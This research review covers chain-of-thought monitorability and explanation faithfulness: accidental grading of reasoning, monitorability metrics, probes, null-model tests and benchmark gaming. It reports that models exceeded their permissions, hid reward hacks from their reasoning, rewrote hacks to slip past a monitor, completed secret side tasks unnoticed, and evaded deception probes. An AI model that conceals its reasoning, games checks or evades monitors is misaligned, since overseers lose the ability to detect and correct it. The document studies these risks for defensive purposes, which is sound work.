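That protection may be weakening. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, review what the main developers have published about their models' reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought showed. Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability for Claude Mythos 5.1, while Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. A model with this ability may never use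 it to conceal anything, but training that rewards concealment would probably produce it more easily.

OpenAI also reported a substantial decrease in Astra's monitorability. This need not result from pressure on its reasoning, because Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the release, argues that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now relies on it for.

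### Which preferences are risky

The framework applies to a developer's taste as well as to explicit rules, as long as her taste affects the reward. This can happen by design, by accident when graders are shown the reasoning, or as a side effect of training on answers.

A preference for legible reasoning is among the safer ones. Davies and Bearman recommend rating legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), regardless of whether the reasoning is correct or faithful. A clear account of a cheat could score 4, so rewarding legibility gives a model no reason to leave the cheat out. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively reaches the same view. However, a model can also write a legible account of something it didn't do, so a high score is not evidence of faithfulness.

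Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks innocent is riskier, but the risk depends on the task. In the invented example, a penalty for mentioning cheats conflicts with the output reward only until the developers fix the tasks so that cheating earns nothing. An honest solution can then earn the output reward and avoid the penalty.

A preference for reasoning that looks sensible can cause the same trouble without any misconduct. Suppose a language model diagnoses pneumonia from written X-ray reports, and the hospital's name at the top of each report helps predict the diagnosis. The developer rewards reasoning that discusses the lungs and penalizes reasoning that mentions the hospital. As long as the name improves accuracy, the best-scoring model uses it but writes only about the lungs. If the developer deletes the name and anything else that identifies the hospital, this preference does no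 harm.

But a developer can classify a preference this way only if she knows what kind of computation gets the best results, and she is often reading the reasoning because she doesn't know. If she is unaware that the hospital's name matters, she will see marking down odd remarks about hospitals as ordinary tidying. Asking for legibility is safer because almost any method can be explained clearly, including one she hasn't thought of.

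### Explanations that please a judge

In preference training, a standard step in making chatbots, a reward model usually scores the answer and its explanation together, in place of human raters. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) examines what happens when the reward model rewards a correct answer but penalizes the way the chatbot reached it.

In the "Math Book" task, Llama-3.1-8B answered algebra questions given a set of solved problems that included the solution to the question itself. The researchers instructed the model not to use the solutions. In the second task, the model chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone in a particular profession, such as a toolmaker, and the researchers instructed it not to rely on stereotypes about professions. To measure how much the model relied on the forbidden cue, they replaced the solution with an unrelated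 one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and compared the answers.

The model already used the cues before further training, often without saying so. The researchers then generated 16 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. A developer does something similar when she picks the explanation that reads best.

| | Maths: one answer | Maths: best of 16 | Pronouns: one answer | Pronouns: best of 16 |
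|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (maths) or stereotyped (pronouns) | 75.2% | 93.6% | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Difference made by the cue, in percentage points | 18.8 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 20.9 |
| Explanation admits using the cue | 2.7% | 1.7% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The pronoun task gives the clearer evidence. When the model wasn't shown the profession, it chose the stereotyped pronoun about half the time, with or without selection. When it was shown the profession, selection made stereotyped answers much more common, but admissions rose by only 7 points. On the maths questions, selection didn't increase the difference made by the solution. Accuracy rose largely because the reward model could pick out correct answers, which it would also have done without the cue. But the selected explanations still almost never mentioned the cue, even though it made a 15-point difference.

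The researchers also trained the model on the reward models' rankings. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the cue had produced the answer and the explanation left this out. The harm depended on the reward model. In the pronoun task, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with one reward model but hardly changed with the other (13.2%). In the maths task, it rose only slightly with either.

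Giving the reward model better information helped. When removing the cue changed the model's answer, the researchers added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the cue, before the reward model scored it. Training on the resulting rankings cut unfaithful explanations in the pronoun task from 20.8% to 10.7%, but helped much less in the maths task. A developer who reads a chain of thought is in the same position as the original reward model, because she sees the text but not how the model would have answered without the cue.

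In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how preference training affects human readers. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

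For the passages, one version of the training used a reward model built from the public's choices between chatbots. After this training, people approved 9.4 percentage points more of the answers, though the answers were hardly more accurate. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, that share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though people spent slightly longer checking them.

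When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the trained models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. So the flawed measure caused the problem, not training itself. The researchers warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled as the participants were. The study measured whether people could recognise wrong answers, not unfaithful explanations. But an argument that helps a wrong answer pass inspection would also reassure a developer checking it for faults.

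Explanations still contain information after preference training. In the prediction tests of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the observers' wrong predictions. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive when the model's prediction was wrong.

### Rewarding faithfulness itself

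If training on appearance is the problem, developers could try training on a measure of faithfulness. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They added a word or hint to a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, when asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, a model might answer "to be helpful", but change its answer to "to take credit" if the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The researchers rewarded explanations for mentioning the added word when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it had not.

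They measured success as the correlation between whether an addition changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Training raised this correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and it reached 0.691 on kinds of question not included in training. But training on one kind of addition did little for another. After training on random words, one of the two models reached a correlation of 0.178 for hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The other model showed no such transfer, and training on hints did not transfer to random words.

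The high scores also need caution. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which words changed the model's answer, and they did not update the record. They acknowledge that the model's answers may have drifted towards the record, which would raise the score without making the explanations more honest. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which left less room for a wrong mention but gave readers less context.

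In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether training a model on one measure of faithfulness also improves scores on other measures. They generated several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one measure, and trained the model on the highest-scoring one. In some runs, the training also contrasted it with the lowest-scoring one. They used three small language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

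Four of the measures alter the reasoning and check how the model's confidence in its answer responds:

- Early Answering cuts the reasoning short.
- Adding Mistake inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler Token replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols.
- Paraphrasing rewords the first part without changing its meaning.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, the first three changes should lower the model's confidence and the last should not change it. A different kind of measure, which the researchers call parametric, makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and tests whether the answer changes.

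Training on one of the four text-based measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the first set of questions and 51 of 72 on the second. Both counts exceed the 36 expected by chance if improvement and decline were equally likely, but the improvement is far from reliable. Training on Adding Mistake worsened the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to altered reasoning may also start reacting to harmless rewording.

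The parametric measure was a better target. Training on it improved the text-based measures in 24 of 30 cases on the first set of questions and 23 of 25 on the second. But most of these gains were small, and no measure in the study was definitive, because nobody knows the model's true reasoning.

Combining separately trained models produced much larger gains. For one Llama model, merging the versions trained on Early Answering and Filler Token raised the Early Answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 and also improved the Adding Mistake and Filler Token scores. But the Paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved further from it, from −0.022 to −0.040. A developer who tracked only the first three measures would have missed this decline.

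## Whether weak or accidental pressure matters

In the experiments that taught models to hide their reasons, researchers deliberately based the reward on a monitor's or judge's assessment of the text. A developer who reads some of a model's reasoning and then changes its training applies much weaker pressure, and it isn't obvious how little pressure would do harm. Two accidents disclosed in 2026 offer some evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had both meant to keep written reasoning out of the reward, but both found that some of it had been included.

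### The errors at Anthropic

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, describes a technical error that let the grading code see the model's chain of thought in about 8% of attempts. The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

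Redwood Research lists two earlier incidents. A separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been visible to graders, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on this at the time.

Redwood Research thinks someone who checked 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain exposed reasoning, the chance of finding at least one among the 100 is over 99.9%. At 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, so a company could easily miss an exposure that small.

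Anthropic doesn't know whether the 8% changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never managed this while writing long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview did in about 3.8% of cases. It did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on a similar test, and worse at keeping a password secret through a long conversation. Replacing its reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on maths, so it was probably not using the wording as a private code.

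None of these results isolates the effect of the error. Opus 4.6 was affected by the same error, so it can't serve as an error-free comparison, and Mythos Preview is more capable in general, which could explain the 3.8% by itself. To measure the error's effect, Anthropic would have to train the same model again without it.

Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, unconnected to any released model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning. The share of reward hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Exposing the reasoning can therefore make a model less likely to mention its cheating, although the comparison doesn't show how little exposure is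 enough.

### The evidence from OpenAI

Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect when graders saw this reasoning, ran it on past training runs, and found that some had seen it for several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's argument that this did little damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

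According to the review, OpenAI relied on two lines of evidence. First, graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. Second, a monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

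Redwood Research concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. If the graders had been reacting strongly to the reasoning, or if the models had become much harder to monitor, at least one of the two checks should have detected it. The size of the effect that the checks could miss depends largely on how the score works.

### What the monitorability score measures

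The score comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A second model reads the first model's output and predicts something about its behaviour, for instance whether it cheated. The score is:

true positive rate × true negative rate

The first rate is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the second is the share of other cases it does not flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25.

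The 13 evaluations are of three kinds. Some give the model an impossible coding task, so that passing the tests proves it cheated, and check whether the monitor can spot the cheating. Others use maths and physics problems that experts believe a model can solve only with certain theorems, and check whether the reasoning mentions one of them. The rest change the question, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.

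The hint tests can give a full score even when a model leaves some of its hint use unmentioned. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model without a hint picks a given option 25% of the time. With a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. Researchers see only the 25% and the 85%. They can infer that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or 71%, and a monitor that flags this share receives the full sensitivity score. But the hint actually caused 80 of the 85, so the model could stop mentioning it in a quarter of those 80 cases without necessarily lowering the score. Guan and colleagues recommend tasks where the model rarely gives the hinted answer by chance, which narrows the gap between the inferred minimum and the true share.

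They also tested whether the score would detect training that discourages certain kinds of reasoning. When they rewarded a model for generally unrevealing reasoning, the score dropped sharply, mostly because the model wrote much less. When they penalised another model for mentioning any of three specific topics, including reward hacking, the score fell slightly on only one of the 13 evaluations. Guan and colleagues suspect that the topics seldom came up in training, so the penalty seldom applied.

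Narrow pressure didn't make the model secretive in general, which is reassuring. But narrow damage is hard to see in an average. If one of 13 evaluations falls by 0.13 and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 0.01.

### An effect too small to notice

Redwood Research describes a scenario that would pass both of OpenAI's checks. Suppose that in 0.1% of the attempts the affected grader sees, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power. The grader marks those attempts down and otherwise ignores the reasoning. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning this goal, and the rest of its reasoning stays as informative as before.

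The share of all attempts involved is:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

The figure should be 1.5 in 100,000. The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which would be right if the reasoning had affected 1% of the grader's scores instead of 0.1%. OpenAI's comparison can't rule out 1%, because graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, and another 1% would be hard to notice.

Whether so few attempts could matter depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI hasn't published. Redwood Research guesses ten trillion tokens. The marked-down attempts would then contain about 150 million tokens, or 1.5 billion at the higher rate. Redwood argues that the higher figure, though a small share of the run, might exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines. The scenario as described has only a tenth as many marked-down tokens, which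 weakens the argument.

The review also mentions experiments in which OpenAI deliberately let graders see reasoning. All but one involved more exposed samples than any released model had, and various properties of the reasoning didn't change. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI examined, but thinks rare remarks about goals might change at a different rate. It puts the chance that the training suppressed such remarks at about 3%.

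Even then, a monitor would probably catch a harmful action, because the model would still tend to write about what it was doing. But developers would lose the occasional remark that reveals what a model is inclined to do. Such remarks may be the most valuable part of the reasoning for someone who reads it to find faults she hasn't thought of.

### Pressure that never touches the reasoning

Training can still put pressure on reasoning that the grader doesn't see. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one can change the other, an effect known as spillover. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives the example of training answers to look good to a preference model, which could also make the reasoning that precedes them look better.

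Mythos Preview may be a case of this. The responses it shows users, which graders score, sometimes include text that resembles its private reasoning. Anthropic says training could make this visible thinking more user-friendly, and that the habit could carry over to the private reasoning, which might then reveal fewer secrets. Redwood Research suspects this kind of overlap has affected the reasoning of Anthropic's models more than the accidental exposures have.

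OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) suggests that spillover can also occur because some thoughts tend to lead to answers that score badly. Suppose the imaginary language model that diagnoses pneumonia from written X-ray reports relies partly on the hospital's name. The developer penalises only answers that mention the hospital and never lets the grader see the reasoning. When the model mentions the hospital in its reasoning, it is more likely to mention it in its answer. Training that discourages such answers may therefore discourage the reasoning that leads to them, even if the name still affects the diagnosis.

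Models can also inherit habits of reasoning. Developers often begin training a new model by having it imitate transcripts from earlier models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The effects of that incentive may have survived, although Anthropic says it no longer generally trains models in ways that directly reward their reasoning for looking a particular way. Redwood Research says that OpenAI also trains some models on the outputs of earlier ones. Redwood thinks it very plausible that spillover and inheritance both matter more than OpenAI's small exposure, and warns against focusing too much on exposure.

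### Where a developer's choices fit in

An exposed grader pushes the model slightly in the same direction every time it scores an attempt. A developer who inspects explanations may make only twenty decisions in a project, but each one can change the data, the tasks or the starting point for an entire training run. Twenty decisions could hardly teach a model to avoid a remark that appears once in a thousand attempts, unless one of them sets up training that teaches the model to avoid it.

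Selecting transcripts for the next model to imitate is such a choice. Suppose the developer of the diagnosis model collects 1,000 of its transcripts, and the hospital's name influenced the diagnosis in 500 of them. The reasoning mentions this influence in 200 of those cases and omits it in the other 300. The developer finds the remarks about hospitals odd and throws those 200 transcripts away.

| | Before | After |
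|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,000 | 800 |
| Diagnoses influenced by the name | 500 (50%) | 300 (37.5%) |
| Influenced diagnoses whose reasoning admits it | 200 (40%) | 0 (0%) |

If the next model imitates the remaining transcripts exactly, it will rely on the name somewhat less, and its reasoning will never mention that reliance. Later training could change both figures, but Guan and colleagues warn that even one early round of training on the content of the reasoning might have effects that last through a full run of reinforcement learning.

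The numbers are invented, but the practice exists. Anthropic says that it trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, and that filters with access to the reasoning screened some of those transcripts. It doesn't say that the filters removed admissions of this kind, and a filter for nonsense or computer errors might be harmless.

Anthropic also describes something close to the inspection loop in its own work. It doesn't train directly against its monitors or alignment audits, but it sometimes acts on their results, so they influence training indirectly. It acknowledges that a team could overfit an evaluation by checking it often while making changes with many degrees of freedom, much as if it had trained on the evaluation.

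The changes a team makes can matter more than how often it inspects explanations. After early versions of Mythos Preview exceeded their permissions during internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour. The tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, so the model would earn no reward by exceeding its permissions more discreetly. OpenAI's repairs to its coding tasks had the same advantage.

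A short experiment by Anthropic suggests that ten or fewer rounds of revision could be enough when the revisions are aimed directly at passing the test. The researchers took transcripts of reward hacking that a training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to notice the hacking. A single rewrite never got a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds, with five versions in each, and received the monitor's comments between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

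Anthropic considers the ten-round version unrealistically hostile because the company doesn't train against that monitor. A developer debugging a prompt or a label isn't trying to fool anyone either. But if she keeps rewriting it until she has no more objections, her objections play the same role as the monitor's comments, and ten rounds of rewriting is not many.

### Other reasons reasoning becomes less informative

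Even if reasoning becomes less informative while developers are inspecting it, inspection may not be the cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that can make models harder to monitor: solving problems without writing down any steps, and controlling what the written steps contain.

The first ability can improve without any preference for good-looking explanations. It improved as models got better at predicting text in the early stage of training, before they learned to write long chains of thought, and some changes to the network's design improved it too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with text prediction. The post also cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design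 that sends its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything.

The second ability is harder to interpret. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. In March 2026, however, OpenAI had reported that in two families of openly available models, this control fell quickly with more training of the later kind. The effect may therefore depend on how developers do that training. The link with model-written text would fit inheritance, but it would also arise if models became better at following style instructions.

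*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's independent tests of leading models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

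The length of the reasoning also matters. Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's large training runs and found that monitorability rose at first and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a marked dip in the middle of one run. These changes largely matched changes in how much the models wrote. A company that trains its model to reason more briefly, perhaps to save money, could therefore lower monitorability without anyone objecting to what the reasoning said.

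Davies and Bearman treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator, and suggest looking for the earliest condition that has failed. They accept that developers can't always isolate the cause, but think it is still useful to know that monitorability has declined.

Simple cues are the hardest to trace in this way. A model may need written steps to work through a long proof, but it never needs them to notice a hospital's name, so it mentions the name only because it tends to. Redwood Research expects training against reasoning to change such tendencies more than it changes what a model can do without writing. Mentions of the hospital could therefore disappear fairly easily if a developer disliked odd remarks, but also if a change merely made the reasoning shorter.

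## Checks that inspection has not shaped

Supporters of all three views would welcome a held-out check, a test that has played no part in choosing or changing the model or its explanation. They disagree about whether developers can get one. Wentworth expects the surviving faults to be ones nobody thought to test for. MacDermott's calculation assumes that a good test exists and that developers save it for the end. If analysts select only among explanations, someone can still test the network, but they face the same choice of methods and settings.

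### Whether anything is left to test with

The dispute is clearest over training on a model's internal activity. Researchers often read this activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect, for instance, lying. Developers could lower a model's reward whenever the probe detects a lie. Neel Nanda defends research on such methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026).

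Nanda argues that all training uses stand-ins for what developers want, and also considers when a model would learn to evade the probe. Training tends to find the solution that is easiest to learn. If a model can do well only by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust. But if an honest solution is available, defeating the probe only has to be harder than learning that solution.

He also expects other tools to keep working. A model trained against a fixed probe may represent lying in a way that this probe misses, but developers can probably train a new probe afterwards. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, since this pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. A developer would do something similar if she switched to a new explanation method each time a map came out clean, then corrected the network until the new method's map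 was clean too.

The safety researcher Bronson Schoen replied that the argument depends on having a held-out detector. In his comment, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reprints, he orders the checks by how early they come in the process that produces a model's behaviour. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and, earlier still, the internal activity. If they train on the internal activity and the signs of trouble disappear, the trouble may only be hidden, and they have nothing earlier to check. Schoen also expects AI companies to assume that a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise.

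Nanda answered that "held out detector" covers many different tools. If simple probes fail, more complex ones may work, and a probe for one concept may keep working when a probe for another fails. He also thinks it is an open question whether interpretability is useful as a final test, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a FAR.AI experiment that gives each of them some support. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks evaded deception probes in two ways. Some changed their internal activity so that the probes no longer responded, and others justified the cheating in their output. A new probe might detect the changed activity, but it could have less to find in a model that presents its cheating as legitimate. The models behaved honestly when trained with a heavy enough penalty and kept close to their starting point.

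### Dividing the tests

The same essay proposes using some tests to make corrections and saving others for the end. The imaginary X-ray team could debug with saliency maps and films from its two hospitals, and save films from a third hospital for the final test.

The reserved test adds less if it misses the same faulty networks as the tests already used. In the earlier repair example, when a third of the cures were real, 37 of 100 networks were sound and all 100 passed the team's check. If 90% of the sound networks and 10% of the faulty ones also pass the reserved test, a network that passes has an 84% chance of being sound. But if the third hospital uses the same scanners as one of the others, networks that rely on scanner texture may do well there too. If 60% of the faulty networks pass, the chance drops to 47%.

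If a team repairs its network after failing the reserved test and then repeats the test, the test becomes part of the development loop. The essay quotes the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that models should face stricter scrutiny the more rounds of adjustment they have been through. Statisticians apply the same principle when they divide their significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so that twenty attempts at a 5% test must each meet a 0.25% threshold.

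Teams can also spoil a reserved test by accident. Redwood Research warns that training on examples that merely resemble the test cases can be enough.

The essay suggests that training against every available test could be worth considering if the tests were diverse enough, and notes that parents rarely leave part of a child's upbringing undone just to have something to test. A commenter replied that giving up held-out tests should be an emergency measure, because developers need them to tell good behaviour from concealment. For most debugging, the commenter's argument is stronger, because setting aside some X-rays is a small sacrifice.

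### Running the analysis on a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar test for neural networks. Researchers build a null model, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism they are looking for, and run their whole analysis on it. If the null model yields an equally good explanation, the original result is weak evidence for the mechanism.

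The paper's example uses BERT with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal activity over the words of each sentence. In each layer, they found the directions along which these averages varied most, then tested whether a sentence's position along each direction correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the usual 5% level, but none would be after a correction for the number of tests.

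The researchers also trained a probe on the random network's activity, and it predicted the verdicts better than chance. It probably succeeded because a random network still turns each word into its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" goes with negative reviews. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the network had worked out the reviewer's opinion.

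To test a trained network, the researchers compare its score with the scores of many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (number of random networks + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the same result would still put p below 0.05.

With this test, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted verdicts much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. In another model, Pythia-160m, the last layers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names clearly better than the last layers of versions that kept the trained word embeddings but had random layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation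 in location, and the random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network.

### What a null model misses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from cases where several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. An estimation error is a result that would change with another sample, another random starting point, or a proper correction for the number of tests. More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, but more data of the same kind won't help when the explanations fit equally well.

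The paper illustrates this with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An analyst who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces every output, and one who switches off A finds that B alone does too. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But if an analyst sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, so B can't be the whole explanation. The same experiment on B shows that A can't be the whole explanation either.

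A pneumonia detector might respond to either a hospital's metal marker or its scanner's texture. If the team blacked out the marker and saw no change in the answers, they might conclude that the detector ignores it. Adding the marker to films from another hospital would reveal the mistake.

Comparison with a random network (a null model) catches methods whose results hardly depend on training, such as Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs, and label scores that are as high for random networks as for trained ones. If a map highlights the lung because the network has learned to recognise scanner texture there, the comparison won't reveal the fault, because it comes from training.

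Comparisons with a random network also don't show whether correcting a network's maps has corrected the network itself. A network trained to highlight lungs would easily beat a random one. A better comparison is with a network corrected in the same way but with meaningless highlights. Shrestha and colleagues made this comparison and found that random highlights raised accuracy as much as human ones.

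The comparison also has to repeat any selection the developer made. If she tried five methods and kept the most convincing map, she should do the same for each random network, preferably without knowing which network is which. Otherwise she is comparing the best of five maps with a single map from each random network.

### Scoring explanations automatically

Replacing the developer's eye with a score might seem to solve the problem. For highlighted words, a common score is comprehensiveness:

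comprehensiveness = confidence given the whole text − confidence without the highlighted words

If a model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed, the score is the difference, 0.3. A high score is supposed to mean that the model relied on those words.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised this score without improving any explanation. They added a detector that recognises whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words or is missing them. The original model answers as before for complete texts. When the highlighted words are missing, the system reports zero confidence in the original answer, which raises a score of 0.3 to 0.7.

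On film reviews, the F1 score stayed at 92.4% throughout, while comprehensiveness changed as follows:

| Source of the highlights | Original score | Score with the detector added |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, random highlights scored higher than any real method did without it. On two of the other datasets the detector sometimes mistook a complete text for an altered one, which lowered F1 by up to 1.5 points.

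Using a separate model as the judge didn't prevent this kind of cheating. EVAL-X trains its own evaluator to predict the right answer from texts with random words hidden, then shows the evaluator only the highlighted words. The test is meant to expose highlights that merely encode the model's verdict. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review most typical of the model's verdict, without looking at how the model had reached it. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the model's 92.5% for the highlights to pass.

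No ordinary developer would build such a detector, but training on the score could have a similar effect, because texts with missing words are easy to recognise. This weakens the evidence from *REFER*, where training for faithfulness improved scores of this type but didn't make the network better at avoiding shortcuts. The network may have come to depend more on the highlighted words, or it may have learned to respond differently to incomplete texts.

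### Fixing the procedure in advance

A developer could also try to detect biased selection afterwards. Hinns and colleagues tested how well this works for counterfactual explanations. In their example, a provider explains an income classifier's decisions, generates ten explanations per person and hides any that involve sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor gets the code and reruns it.

If the provider claims to report the nearest alternative, the auditor soon finds cases where a nearer one existed. If the provider instead claims to report the alternative that changes the fewest features, the deception shows in none of the first ten cases and in eight of the first 100. An auditor who drew ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

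Auditing is harder when the auditor doesn't know the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any feature with runs that avoided the sensitive ones, using 50 seeds for the classifier and 50 for the search. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so by that measure the biased explanations looked better. This can happen because the search stops at the first alternative that works, and ruling out some features can lead it by chance to a simpler one.

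Finding one better alternative explanation is enough to expose cherry-picking, but ruling out cherry-picking would require checking every alternative. Rerunning the code can confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but not that the provider tried no other procedure. Hinns and colleagues therefore want providers to commit to a procedure beforehand, including the seeds or a way of averaging over them. They also want searches to be limited by number of steps instead of time, and industries such as banking to agree on shared standards.

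Mahale fixed his plan in advance for the circuit study, but a developer can't plan a whole debugging session before she knows what is wrong. She could explore freely and fix only the final check, by writing down at the start which method, settings and films she will use for the map she reports. This would stop her from choosing among explanations at the end, but she could still adjust the network until it looked good under that procedure, unless a colleague kept the details from her.

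### An experiment on the inspection loop

Measuring whether explanations become more faithful is difficult when nobody knows what drives the model. OpenAI calls the faithfulness of written reasoning "operationally hard or impossible to measure" and measures monitorability instead. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by planting a spurious cue and testing directly whether a network relies on it.

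Suppose researchers give developers a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays with two planted cues, a visible marker and a faint texture over the lungs. Some developers see explanations after each round of changes, while others see only test scores. Everyone gets the same number of training runs. Half of those who see explanations are allowed only to discard a network and train a new one, while the other half are allowed to repair it.

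Afterwards, in a test no developer has seen, the researchers add each cue to healthy films and count how often the network switches to "pneumonia". They also make a map for every final network, using a procedure fixed beforehand, and collect the map each developer who saw explanations would choose to present. Outside readers rate how convincing the maps are and predict whether adding a cue would change the answer. The researchers measure faithfulness by comparing these predictions with those of readers who see no map.

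The three views predict different results, compared with the developers who saw only scores:

| View | Reliance on the cues | Maps made by the fixed procedure | Maps the developers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection optimises for appearance | Little or no lower | More convincing, but predictions no better | More convincing, but predictions no better |
| Rejection is safer than repair | Lower after rejection than after repair | Predictions better after rejection than after repair | No specific prediction |
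| Analysts select among explanations | About the same | About the same | More convincing than the fixed maps, with worse predictions |

If inspection works, reliance on the cues would fall and readers' predictions would improve at least as much as their ratings. Researchers could show another group scrambled explanations, like those in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, to test whether any benefit comes from the information in the maps or just from pausing to think.

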